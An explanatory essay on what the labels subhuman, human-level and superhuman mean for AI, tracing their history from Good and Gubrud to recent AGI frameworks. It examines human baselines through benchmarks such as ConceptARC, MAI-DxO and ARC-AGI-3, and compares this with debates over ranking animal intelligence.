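# Subhuman, human-level and superhuman AI: what the categories mean and whether they match natural intelligence

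## What do the labels subhuman, human-level and superhuman mean, and where do they come from?

People use the labels subhuman, human-level and superhuman to compare artificial intelligence (AI) systems with humans. A subhuman system performs worse than a stated group of people, a human-level system performs about as well, and a superhuman system performs better. The labels appear in research papers, company announcements and most forecasts of AI progress, usually without a definition.

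People apply these labels both to performance at a single task, such as chess, and to a system as a whole. When applied to whole systems, the labels become three stages of development: narrow AI, which can do one task or a small family of tasks; artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches people across most cognitive tasks; and artificial superintelligence (ASI), which far exceeds people in virtually every cognitive domain. Much confusion comes from switching between the two uses.

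### A result on one task

When applied to a single task, the labels describe a system's result. A common list divides these results into five grades, each of which can be illustrated with a game.

| Grade | Meaning | A game where AI fitted the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | No player could do better | Checkers, since 2007 |
| Superhuman | Better than all people | Chess, since about 1997 |
| High-human | Better than most people | StarCraft II, in 2019 |
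| Par-human | About as well as most people | Many Atari 2600 video games, in 2015 |
| Subhuman | Worse than most people | Angry Birds, in 2020 |

The dates matter because a grade applies only to the programs of its time. Chess programs went through nearly every grade on the list. In 1966, a human master could easily beat a computer. By 1991, a program on a home computer could trade wins with a strong amateur. Just before 1996, the best machines played like exceptionally strong people, and by 2006 the machine always won. People who watched this happen might understandably expect the same progress in other fields.

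Unlike the other labels, "optimal" compares a player with the best possible play rather than with people. Most adults can learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly in a few minutes, so a perfect tic-tac-toe program is optimal but not superhuman.

To measure abilities that are harder to score than skill at a board game, researchers build a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. They give the same tasks to many AI systems, and ideally to some people too, so that the scores can be compared. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind proposal for comparing AI with people ability by ability, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recommend keeping the questions private, because a system that saw the answers during training can score well without having the ability. They also recommend testing each ability with several differently built tasks, since a task's format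 can raise or lower the scores of both people and machines.

These labels can be applied to an AI model or to an AI system. A model is the trained program itself, whose behaviour comes from adjusting a huge number of internal values to fit data. People nearly always use a system, which combines a model with standing instructions, tools such as a search engine, and sometimes other models it can call on. Burnell and colleagues argue for testing the whole system, because developers often don't disclose how the parts fit together and the model's score alone would be a poor guide to the product in use. They concede that the same model will then be rated more or less intelligent depending on what engineers have added to it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. A claim that a model is superhuman at programming is therefore often a claim about the whole system.

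With those cautions, using the labels for a single task is fairly unproblematic. Someone has to specify the task, the scoring rule and the people the AI is compared with. After that, choosing the label is mostly a matter of comparing scores.

### A rank for a whole system

Using the labels to rank whole systems requires much stronger assumptions. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) describe the reasoning behind such rankings and reject it. In what they call the linear model, also called the single-scale view, all intelligent beings can be placed at least roughly on one line from less to more intelligent, with humans marking the important point. Narrow AI falls below the human mark, AGI at or near it, and superintelligence above it.

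A pocket calculator is superhuman by the one-task list because it is better at long multiplication than anyone alive. By the three stages it is narrow AI, if it counts as AI at all, and ranks at the bottom, below any ordinary person. Both classifications are correct, because the list measures performance, or how well a system does a task, while the stages measure breadth, or how many kinds of task it can do.

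Suppose we score ten tasks, including arithmetic, from 0 to 100, so that a typical adult gets 50 on each. A calculator gets 100 for arithmetic and 0 for the other nine. It is superhuman if we compare best scores, since its best is twice the adult's, but subhuman if we compare averages, since its average is 10, a fifth of the adult's. The result also depends on who chose the tasks. People who call the calculator subhuman have decided that breadth matters more, which is sensible for most purposes, but the label doesn't show that they made this choice.

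A chart that shows the path from narrow AI to ASI as a single rising line combines two kinds of progress, first in breadth and then in performance. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, quoted by Chilson and Schwitzgebel, wrote in 2005 that narrow AI already did its particular job "at human levels or better". He expected it to approach humanlike ability by becoming less narrow. The step from narrow AI to AGI is therefore a gain in breadth. Breadth barely needs to grow between AGI and ASI, since an AGI already covers most cognitive tasks, so the gain there has to come in performance.

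The three stages also leave out a system that can attempt nearly anything people do but does nearly all of it worse. Such a system would have general intelligence at a subhuman level, so it would be neither narrow nor human-level. Chilson and Schwitzgebel mention a natural example when they remark that apes presumably have general intelligence too.

The people who made these terms popular already distinguished how capable a system is from how general it is. The philosopher Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, the book that did most to spread that word, refused to count the chess program Deep Fritz as a superintelligence because it was smart only at chess. When he meant outstanding ability in one field, he named the field, as in "engineering superintelligence". The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who did most to spread the term AGI, gave a formal definition that separates how general an intelligence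 is from how great it is. A 2023 Google DeepMind scheme for grading levels of AGI also scores performance and generality separately. People tend to merge the two later, when they need one word for a headline or a forecast.

### Where the terms come from

The superhuman category came first. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, published the following year, the British mathematician Good (1964) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This definition requires both breadth, because it covers "all the intellectual activities", and performance far above that of even the most capable people. Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better ones, which could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

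Some of Good's remarks show how he pictured the scale. A speaker on British television had objected that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since people can already make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be a poor investment, but thought that anyone who could build one could "fairly probably" get ultraintelligence for double the money. This treats intelligence as a quantity, like horsepower, that a buyer can get more of. He also noted an estimate that whales have about three times as many neurons as people, and added, apparently half in jest, that some whales might be ultraintelligent. But he recognized that abilities did not rise together. In chess, he wrote, the machine was faster and more accurate at routine calculation, but the human player had more imagination.

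By the 1990s, "superhuman" was in use alongside "ultraintelligent". In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vinge quoted Good's definition as an early recognition of what "superhuman intelligence" would imply. He considered the creation of such an intelligence the essence of what he called the Singularity, a point beyond which human affairs could not continue as before.

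The middle tier's present name, "artificial general intelligence", comes from a 1997 paper about war, Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security*. Gubrud was worried about arms races between countries with fully automated factories and armies, and he needed a term for the software that would run them. He used "advanced artificial general intelligence" to mean systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can reason with general knowledge, and that could do nearly any industrial or military job that would otherwise need a human mind. The systems didn't have to be conscious, as long as they could do the work.

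"Rival or surpass" covers everything from human parity upward, so Gubrud's AGI included both human-level and superhuman machines. He doubted that there would be much of a distinct human-level stage. He argued that a machine that merely reproduced human intelligence would probably surpass human capability at once, because it would never tire, would have direct access to fast calculation and databases, and could be copied without twenty years of schooling. He thought it more realistic to expect AI to develop through odd and unexpected forms, "bypassing human equivalence".

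Hardly anyone noticed the phrase, and it was later invented again. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recalls that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond, with the working title "Real AI". In *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, a 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), he says he dropped that title because narrow AI is real AI too. He emailed friends for ideas, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". (A 2026 account co-written by Legg dates this to 2001.) Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later, when someone pointed it out to him.

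Kurzweil was then calling much the same thing "strong AI". Goertzel disliked the implied opposite, "weak AI", because it seemed an odd description of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. He liked that "general" echoed the g factor, a statistical measure of the general ability that IQ tests try to measure. But he admitted that the word was an overstatement, because every real system will handle some kinds of problem better than others.

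As Burnell and colleagues quote it, that book defines an AGI as a system that has a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control, can solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts, and can learn to solve problems that it did not know about when its makers built it. This definition does not compare AGI with humans. Later definitions added that comparison, or perhaps brought it back, since Gubrud had used one. By 2025 Google DeepMind was describing AGI as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks, and people in 2026 used definitions of that sort when they argued over whether AGI had arrived.

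In *Beyond AI* (2007), the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall tried to replace the labels with a set of terms built on Greek prefixes. His chapter "Kinds of Minds" starts with hypohuman AI, which is below people, and ends with hyperhuman AI, which is far above them. He rejected "human-equivalent" as a misleading name for the middle, because chess programs had already passed the human range while programs for reading and writing had not yet entered it. He instead used "diahuman", from the Greek for "through" or "across", for a period during which one ability after another crosses the human range. He thought in 2007 that this period was just beginning. Two other terms can apply at any level of intelligence. A parahuman AI is designed to work alongside people, and an allohuman AI has different senses or motives.

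Hall measured AI above the human range by how many people it could match. His epihuman AI, the stage just past diahuman, is equivalent to about a thousand very bright people working on one project, and a hyperhuman AI is equivalent to a thousand epihuman AIs. This leaves open whether "above human" means a better mind or only more minds, and Bostrom's writings support both readings. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) ruled out companies and the scientific community as superintelligences. He wrote that they can do things no individual can, but they are not intellects, and nobody can hold a conversation with the scientific community. His 2014 book, however, includes among the milestones towards superintelligence the point where a machine equals the combined intellectual capability of all humanity.

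His definition of superintelligence also changed. In the 1998 paper, a superintelligence had to be far more intelligent than the "best human brains" in nearly all fields, and Bostrom named social skills, general wisdom and scientific creativity among them. The better-known 2014 definition is a mind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in nearly every field that matters, with no mention of the best brains. *Superintelligence* also reports expert surveys that used a third standard, this one for human-level AI: a machine able to do most human jobs "at least as well as a typical human". The experts estimated how long it would take to get from there to superintelligence, and their combined answers gave a 10% chance within two years and a 75% chance within thirty. In other interviews, some researchers who were asked to predict a date objected that a "human level" of AI was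 ill-defined or misleading. Their complaint seems fair, since the interval in the surveys runs from a typical human to a mind well beyond any human.

A few years later the management scholars Andreas Kaplan and Michael Haenlein put the sequence into the form now used in business writing: artificial narrow intelligence, artificial general intelligence and artificial superintelligence. Their third stage features scientific creativity, social skills and general wisdom, which is Bostrom's 1998 list almost word for word. ESCP, the business school where Kaplan was a rector, describes the three as "evolutionary stages". That phrase implies an order that Good's and Gubrud's definitions did not contain, since superintelligence can be defined clearly without specifying what comes before it.

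### The four claims of the single-scale view

Anyone who uses the labels to rank whole systems, and to describe stages that AI passes through, relies on four claims. These claims usually appear together, but any one of them could be false while others were true.

1. Minds can be ranked. For nearly any two minds, one is more intelligent overall, and the answer does not depend on which tasks the person asking happens to value. The ranking may be rough. But talk of an intelligence explosion needs it, because, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out, intelligence cannot grow exponentially on a chart unless there is a single quantity to put on the vertical axis.

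2. Humans occupy one place in the ranking. People differ from one another, so this can only mean that the differences are small beside the whole range. If they are large, then Good's cleverest man and the surveys' typical human are separate targets, and "human-level" needs to specify which of them it means.

3. Natural minds already lie along it. Animals would then form a series that leads up to people, and the scale would have existed before anybody built a computer. Good's joke about whales assumes a scale of this kind, though without reserving the top of it for us.

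4. AI climbs it in order. Systems start below people, draw level and then pull ahead, so that human-level AI arrives before superhuman AI and gives some notice of it. Gubrud, in the first known paper to use the term AGI, expected otherwise.

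## Human-level compared with which humans, and under what conditions?

Suppose a program correctly identifies the bird in 60 of 100 recordings of birdsong. An ordinary adult might get 8 right, a typical member of a birdwatching club 60, and the best field recordist in the country 97. The program is then superhuman compared with the ordinary adult, human-level compared with the club member and subhuman compared with the recordist.

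The conditions of the test matter too. If the ordinary adult can replay each recording, consult a guide to bird calls and spend a weekend on the test, she might also reach 60. The program would then count as human-level rather than superhuman, even though it hadn't changed. Researchers use the term "human baseline" for the people in such a comparison and the conditions under which they took the test.

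### Which people?

The lowest standard in common use is the ordinary adult, though most proposals require some schooling. Burnell and colleagues want a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school, the equivalent of an American high-school diploma. They want a wide sample to capture the full range of human ability, and they require schooling because real work depends on knowledge that people usually build up through formal education. For each of ten mental faculties, they would calculate the percentage of the sample that an AI system outperforms.

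Few people would beat the median on all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would do so. Human abilities tend to be correlated, so the true share is higher, but a system that beats the median on all ten would still be a better all-rounder than the typical member of the sample.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) similarly requires AGI to match or exceed "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". That phrase could cover anyone from a school-leaver to a professor, who would score very differently on a chemistry test.

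People who want to know whether AI can do a job usually compare it with people trained for that job. An ordinary adult would be a useless baseline for surgery, since almost any score would beat theirs. Under OpenAI's charter, AGI means AI that works largely on its own and can "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and much of that work requires training.

A third possible baseline is the best individual alive, as in Good's cleverest man and Bostrom's "best human brains". This works well in chess, where tournaments identify the best players, but badly for an ability such as judging other people's motives, where no competition does. Researchers also cannot find the best person by sampling, since a random thousand adults will almost certainly include no chess grandmaster. Burnell and colleagues therefore use the 99th percentile as their top mark. They considered requiring a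 system to match the best score in the sample, but rejected this because the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to estimate.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop after AGI, sets the highest standard, describing ASI as a system more intelligent and capable than large organizations of humans. The comparison is with tens of thousands of coordinated experts working for ten years with 2010 technology. For 20,000 experts, that is 200,000 years of skilled work. The 2010 date presumably rules out the use of modern AI, since the standard would otherwise rise with each new model.

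Google DeepMind researchers had defined ASI less strictly three years earlier, in a paper that shares two authors with this one, Shane Legg and Allan Dafoe. Their definition only required a system to outperform every individual human across a wide range of tasks. No individual could design an airliner alone, so a system somewhat better than the best individual at everything would meet that definition, but it might still be unable to do what an aircraft manufacturer does and so fall short of the later one.

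### The Levels of AGI

*Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known attempt to attach numbers to the tiers. It reviewed nine definitions of AGI and criticized many as vague. Legg and Goertzel, for instance, had described AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, without specifying which tasks or which people. Morris and colleagues used percentiles to specify which people, and covered breadth in a separate pair of columns in their table.

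| Level | Performance needed | Narrow: a clearly scoped task or set of tasks | General: a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software, compilers | Computing with people in the loop, such as Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based systems, such as SHRDLU | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
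| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Google Assistant, Watson, toxicity detectors; the best language models on some tasks, such as short essays | Not yet achieved |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, Imagen, DALL-E 2 | Not yet achieved |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | Not yet achieved |
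| 5: Superhuman | Better than 100% of humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | Artificial superintelligence: not yet achieved |

Morris and colleagues placed the systems approximately and assessed the language models as of September 2023, so the right-hand column doesn't show where the systems of late 2026 belong. A system must reach a level's cut-off on most tasks to be placed there, and may do much better on some. In 2023, chatbots wrote short essays at the Competent level but were Emerging at most other tasks, so they counted as Emerging AGI overall.

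The table's percentiles compare an AI only with "skilled adults", meaning adults who have the skill that the task requires. An AI's written English, for example, is compared with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. This is sensible for a single task, but it sets a far higher bar than "50th percentile" suggests. If one adult in a hundred can read Sanskrit, the median Sanskrit reader is better at it than 99.5% of adults.

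A Competent AGI has to reach that median on most cognitive tasks. If the tasks include professional work, it must interpret X-rays as well as a typical radiologist, draft contracts as well as a typical lawyer, and match typical practitioners in most other professions. No human has ever been able to do this. Yet Morris and colleagues consider Competent AGI "probably the best catch-all" for existing definitions of AGI. They place OpenAI's definition two levels higher, at Exceptional.

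The baseline also changes partway up the table, from unskilled humans at Level 1 to skilled ones at Level 2. Morris and colleagues don't strictly follow this rule themselves. They rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures are better than most people could draw, but their definition requires it to beat 90% of people who can draw.

The Levels of AGI table divides breadth much more coarsely than performance. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected that it allows only two levels of generality, narrow and general, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts. Their own paper, *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), proposes five, based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied they are. Morris and colleagues themselves leave open which tasks should count and how many a general system must pass. They expect the required share of tasks to be very high but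 probably below 100%, since individual people are generally intelligent without being good at everything.

### Tools, time, practice, pay and cost

Burnell and colleagues recommend giving people and AI systems the same instructions, worked examples, answer format and tools. Matching the tools is awkward because psychologists usually take tools away from the people they test, while many AI systems come with a search engine and a programming language built in.

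Morris and colleagues suggest that the right choice may depend on the task, and give the example of self-driving cars. It would be odd to judge whether such a car is safe enough by comparing it with a driver who has no modern safety aids, because the car wouldn't be replacing that kind of driver. Whenever the label is meant to guide a decision, it seems right to give the people in the baseline the tools they would have in practice. A researcher who wants to compare minds rather than services may have good reason to take the tools away from both sides.

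Most tests count only correct answers, so speed is easy to overlook. Burnell and colleagues point out that a system that fixes a programming error in one minute is much more useful than one that needs six hours, and they propose measuring response speed alongside every ability. A system could then be human-level in accuracy and superhuman in speed, or the other way round.

Practice is harder to equalize. A model may have trained on thousands of puzzles of a kind that a person is seeing for the first time. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs puzzle competitions for AI, found a sign of this when it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on its own older puzzles (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). Those puzzles encode colours as numbers, and the testers hadn't told the model which number stood for which colour, but the model used the right colours in its written reasoning. The Foundation concluded that its puzzles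 were well represented in what the model had learned.

Human scores also depend on whether the participants are trying. Moskvichev and colleagues (2023), in *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, recruited 482 people from two online work platforms to solve visual puzzles. They noticed that participants could always finish sooner by pretending to fail than by working on a problem. They excluded about one person in seven: 55 who gave empty or nonsensical explanations of their answers, all from one platform, and another 12 who failed at least two of the very easiest puzzles. Including these people would probably have lowered the human average and made the machines look better by comparison.

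What counts as human-level can depend on cost. In *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, written for the research project AI Impacts, Grace (2015) distinguishes two machines that people tend to confuse. One can do what a human mind does, whatever the cost, and the other can do it for the price of hiring a human. Grace thought the first could plausibly arrive years before the second and should be much less exciting economically.

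Genewein and colleagues estimate, conservatively, that the computing cost of running a given AI workload falls at least fourfold each year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $61,000 in seven years, which is roughly a professional's salary. If a single professional does that job in a year, human-level AI at human cost would arrive seven years after human-level AI. Someone who predicts "human-level AI by 2030" should say which of the two they mean.

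### One guess or three: ConceptARC

The puzzles Moskvichev and colleagues used form a benchmark called ConceptARC. Each shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one, the rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. The 480 test grids cover 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". The researchers designed the puzzles to be easy for people, and average human accuracy across the concepts was 91%. GPT-4, then a leading model, scored no more than 33% on any concept.

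Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, reported human accuracy of 73% on the same 480 grids, using unpublished data from the 2023 study. This figure is lower than the 2023 one mainly because it counts only the first guess, while the 2023 figure gave credit for a correct answer in any of three guesses.

This was enough to change an AI model's tier. With one guess per grid, OpenAI's o3 got 77.1%, slightly above people's 73% but well below their 91%. The fair comparison is with 73%, since o3 might also have gained from extra guesses. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got 66.0% and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 got 60.2%, both below either human score.

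Those scores come from a version of the test that people never took. The models received each grid as a table of numbers, which is standard for this kind of puzzle, while people saw coloured pictures. When Beger and colleagues gave o3 the pictures, its accuracy fell to 5.6%, or 29.2% when it could also write and run code, both far below people's accuracy. Nobody has tested people on the tables of numbers, where they might do terribly.

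In the same data, at least seven people attempted each of the 480 grids, and for 476 grids at least one person both found the solution and described the rule the designers intended. A small panel that could recognize its best answer would therefore score about 99%. The human score on ConceptARC is 73%, 91% or 99%, depending on whether we count one person's first guess, one person's three guesses or the best answer from several people.

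Beger and colleagues also read the rules that people and models gave, to check how they had reached their correct answers. With code available, about 27% of o3's correct grids came with a rule that was wrong or missed the intended idea, compared with about 7% for people. For the puzzle about the top and bottom objects, for example, Gemini sorted the shapes by size, broke ties by the code number of their colour, and removed the first two. The comparison is imperfect because the team couldn't classify about 19% of the people's rules, but it suggests that o3's narrow lead in accuracy overstates how well it had grasped the concepts.

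### Generalists or specialists: MAI-DxO

In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, an AI system for diagnosis. Earlier medical AI usually received all of a patient's symptoms and test results at once. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), MAI-DxO instead decides what to ask the patient and which tests to order, and revises its theories as the results come in. It does this by simulating a panel of clinical experts who work on the case together.

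The hardest test used 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which publishes unusually puzzling ones. The system diagnosed 83% correctly. Park (2026) reported on the Korean news site iNews24 that generalist physicians correctly diagnosed 22% without reference materials and 36% with textbooks and internet searches.

An earlier version of the comparison shows how strict such conditions can be. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* reports that 21 American and British generalists got 19.9% of the cases right, against 85% for the system, which simulated a panel of experts. The doctors weren't allowed to use search engines, textbooks or AI, or to consult colleagues or specialists.

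The study doesn't show how specialists would have scored, because its physicians were internists and general practitioners. Park cites an objection from the technology site TechCrunch that in a real hospital, specialists or teams would handle cases this hard. Specialists wouldn't be a simple baseline, though, since a cardiologist may be no better than a generalist at recognizing a rare skin disease. The closest match to real practice would be a generalist who can refer each patient to the right specialist. The system would still be well ahead if such a team scored 60%, but it would be subhuman by that baseline if the team scored 90%.

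There is some reason to think the team would do well, since someone eventually diagnosed every case the journal published, usually with a hospital's resources. But this overstates how well people do, because cases that nobody solved are less likely to be published.

On more ordinary cases, from emergency admissions in the United States, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%. The system's lead was 33 percentage points, compared with 47 points on the journal's cases. The result on ordinary cases is probably more useful, since generalists do see such patients. A generalist is also the right baseline for someone whose only alternative is a generalist, whatever a specialist elsewhere might have scored.

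The results support the claim that MAI-DxO is better than generalist physicians at diagnosing written-up cases. Microsoft gave its announcement a more ambitious title, *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, called the results an important step towards that goal. "Superintelligence" normally implies a comparison with the best people, whom the company did not test. Microsoft has begun a clinical study with real patients at a hospital in Boston.

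### A standard setup or an adapted one: ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 to test how efficiently AI systems learn something new. It consists of 135 small video games played on a grid of coloured squares. Players get no instructions and aren't told the goal, so they have to discover both the rules and what counts as winning. The Foundation scores a player on each level by comparing how many actions the player took with how many a human took:

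score = (human's actions ÷ player's actions)²

A player that needs twice as many actions as the human scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more, and an unfinished level earns nothing. The Foundation allows a small bonus for beating the human on a level, but caps each game at 100%.

To set the human baseline in the formula, the ARC Prize Foundation had ten members of the public try each game at a testing centre in San Francisco. For each level, it ranked only the people who finished, by number of actions, and used the person in the middle, or just above the middle if the number of finishers was even. The Foundation writes that humans can solve 100% of the games, but a game qualified if at least two of the ten people completed it. Games that fell short went back to their designers. Six or more people completed many of the games. An average visitor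 to the testing centre would still score well below 100%, because she would get nothing for any level she failed to finish.

At launch, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 led the models with a score of 0.50%, followed by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.40%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 0.20% and xAI's Grok-4.20 at 0.10%. But scores depended heavily on the setup. On a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% when researchers ran it inside a harness, which is software that organizes how a model sees, remembers and acts. On another game, it scored 0.0% with or without the same harness. The researchers had built the harness around a few of the public games, and the Foundation took the result as proof that the benefits of such harnesses do not carry over to new games. It decided to run official tests without a harness and give every model the same short prompt.

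Eight months later, the scores were very different. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes the ARC Prize results in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026), he reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup. So GPT-6.2 Astra is either behind Claude Fable 5.2 or the first system to get full marks, depending on which of its scores you use.

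There are reasonable arguments for both setups. The standard setup treats all models alike and keeps human ingenuity out of the result. The adapted setup is closer to Burnell and colleagues' recommendation to test a whole system as people would use it. Unlike the harness that the Foundation objected to in March, it was adapted to OpenAI's models rather than to a few particular games.

The gap between 70.3% and the human baseline may also be smaller than it looks, because the formula squares the ratio. If the model finished every level and was equally efficient on each, a score of 70.3% would mean it took about 19% more actions than the human. Or it could have matched the human on most levels and failed the rest. Either way, it was below the baseline of successful players but may well have been above the average visitor to the testing centre.

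A score of 100% means that the model at least matched the baseline on every game. Because of the cap, a human-level system and a vastly superhuman one would both get 100%.

The score also leaves out the reasoning a model does between moves, however long or expensive, because only actions that affect the game count. In March, the Foundation put the cost of running a leading model through the full test at tens of thousands of dollars. A person who spent 20 minutes on each of the 135 games, about as long as the designers intended, would need 45 hours, which would cost $2,250 at $50 an hour.

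The Foundation's own competition limits computing power much more tightly. Entries must run offline on a single graphics processor for no more than nine hours. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (November 2026) reports a score of 16.53% under those rules. Leading models reached 70.3% and 79% that month with far more computing power, but the scores are only roughly comparable because the competition uses a separate hidden set of games.

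## Do animal minds form a ladder with humans at the top?

More than two thousand years ago, Aristotle arranged living things in a single ladder of nature, or *scala naturae*, with plants near the bottom, animals above plants and people at the top. If minds form a ladder like this, it makes sense to ask which rung AI systems have reached.

Darwin's theory of evolution eventually ended the idea of a ladder in biology, but it gave the idea new support in psychology. If people descended from other animals, their mental abilities probably began in those animals. In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Darwin wrote that the difference in mind between people and the higher animals, "great as it is, certainly is one of degree and not of kind".

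Minds can differ by degree without fitting on a single scale. A dog's sense of smell, memory and reasoning can each differ from a person's by degree, with the dog ahead on smell and behind on reasoning. Such differences put two minds on one scale only if the separate abilities rise and fall together.

Darwin's younger friend George Romanes assumed that they did. In *Mental Evolution in Animals* (1883), he assigned groups of animals to numbered levels of mental development, and matched each level to the age at which a human infant reaches it. Tufts University's *Animal Cognition* website reproduces the chart. These are some of its rungs:

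| Level | Animals | Age of human infant | Ability that appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | Apes and dogs | 15 months | "Indefinite morality" |
| 27 | Monkeys, cats and elephants | 12 months | Using tools |
| 25 | Birds | 8 months | Recognizing pictures, understanding words |
| 24 | Ants, bees and wasps | 5 months | Communicating ideas |
| 23 | Reptiles, octopuses and their relatives | 4 months | Recognizing people |
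| 21 | Fish and amphibians | 12 weeks | Associating similar things |
| 17 | Starfish and their relatives | 1 week | Memory |

Romanes ranked animals by comparing their abilities with those that children develop. He didn't simply favor our closest relatives, since he put ants above reptiles and dogs level with apes. But his chart had no place for abilities that children never develop, such as a bat's sonar, so no animal could have ranked above humans, whatever it could do.

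The chart also implies that abilities arrive in a fixed order. Tool use comes at level 27 and birds stop at level 25, yet New Caledonian crows make hooked tools out of twigs and use them to pull grubs from holes.

### Branches rather than rungs

Psychologists were still using the ladder in the 1960s. M. E. Bitterman gave learning tasks to goldfish, turtles, pigeons, rats and monkeys, and classified their performance as "ratlike" or "fishlike". Turtles were ratlike in spatial tasks and fishlike in visual ones. Bitterman concluded that "as we ascend the phyletic scale", new ways of coping appear in spatial tasks before visual ones.

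In 1969, William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell objected to the idea that animals form a ladder. Macphail (1987), in *The comparative psychology of intelligence*, recounts their argument that evolution produces a tree, with every living species at the tip of its own branch and none higher or lower than another. Goldfish and rats have been evolving for equally long since their lineages split, so a goldfish is not a primitive form of a rat, and comparing the two cannot reveal what the rat's ancestors were like. In an online textbook, the psychologist Russ Dewey makes the same point about the sequence rat, cat, monkey, human. Cats did not descend from rats, nor monkeys from cats, so there is no reason to expect their mental abilities to form a smooth progression.

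This objection refutes the ladder as a history of the mind, but it doesn't rule out ranking living species by ability. We can rank cheetahs and tortoises by speed even though cheetahs did not descend from tortoises. Macphail likewise thought it reasonable to call one species more intelligent than another if it could solve a wider range of problems, even if their intelligence had evolved along quite different paths.

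He also worked out that for the ladder to be literally true, intelligence would have to evolve in the same order in every lineage, with each new mental device added to the earlier ones and depending on all of them. An animal from any branch could then illustrate a stage that others had passed through. Some psychologists have defended a version of this. *Anangenetic Theory in Comparative Psychology*, a reply to Campbell and Hodos, argues that evolution does bring improvement, and that a series of levels of complexity can replace the old ladder. The position is coherent, but it needs evidence that the levels come in the same order in every lineage, and the tool-making crows are at least hard to fit into the order Romanes proposed.

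### Could a goldfish be as intelligent as a chimpanzee?

Macphail surveyed the experiments on vertebrates and concluded that nobody had yet demonstrated a difference in intelligence, in kind or in amount, between any two non-human species. He argued that we should assume there were no differences until somebody demonstrated one.

Macphail reached this conclusion by examining why animals fail tests. An animal may fail because it isn't hungry enough, because it can't see the stimulus well, or because the task calls for hands and it has wings. Researchers can't equalize these "contextual variables" across species, since it makes no sense to ask whether a fish is as hungry as a rat. They can repeat the test under many conditions to see whether the animal fails under all of them, but this takes a long time and few had done it. One species' success also proves nothing about a species that nobody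 has tested. Macphail noted, for example, that if a chimpanzee learned a language, that would not show that pigeons can't.

One of Bitterman's examples is about disappointment. Rats that had been running down an alley for 256 food pellets slowed sharply when the reward fell to 16, and ran even more slowly than rats that had only ever received 16. Goldfish swimming for 40 worms did not slow at all when the reward fell to 4. Bitterman took this difference as a sign that rats form expectations and fish don't.

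But rats don't always show the effect either. When experimenters weakened a sugar-water reward, rats running down an alley did not slow below the comparison group. Bitterman later found that goldfish learn to associate a colour with a line when the two have appeared together, which is the kind of learning he had said fish lacked. Pigeons did worse than rats in a maze where they had to remember which arms they had already visited, but they did as well as rats after other researchers made fairly small changes to the maze and the training.

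Macphail made an exception only for humans. He suggested that we have the same basic general intelligence as other vertebrates plus an inborn device for acquiring language, and that language makes us far better than they are at solving problems. His ladder therefore has two rungs, with humans on the upper one and all other vertebrates on the lower one.

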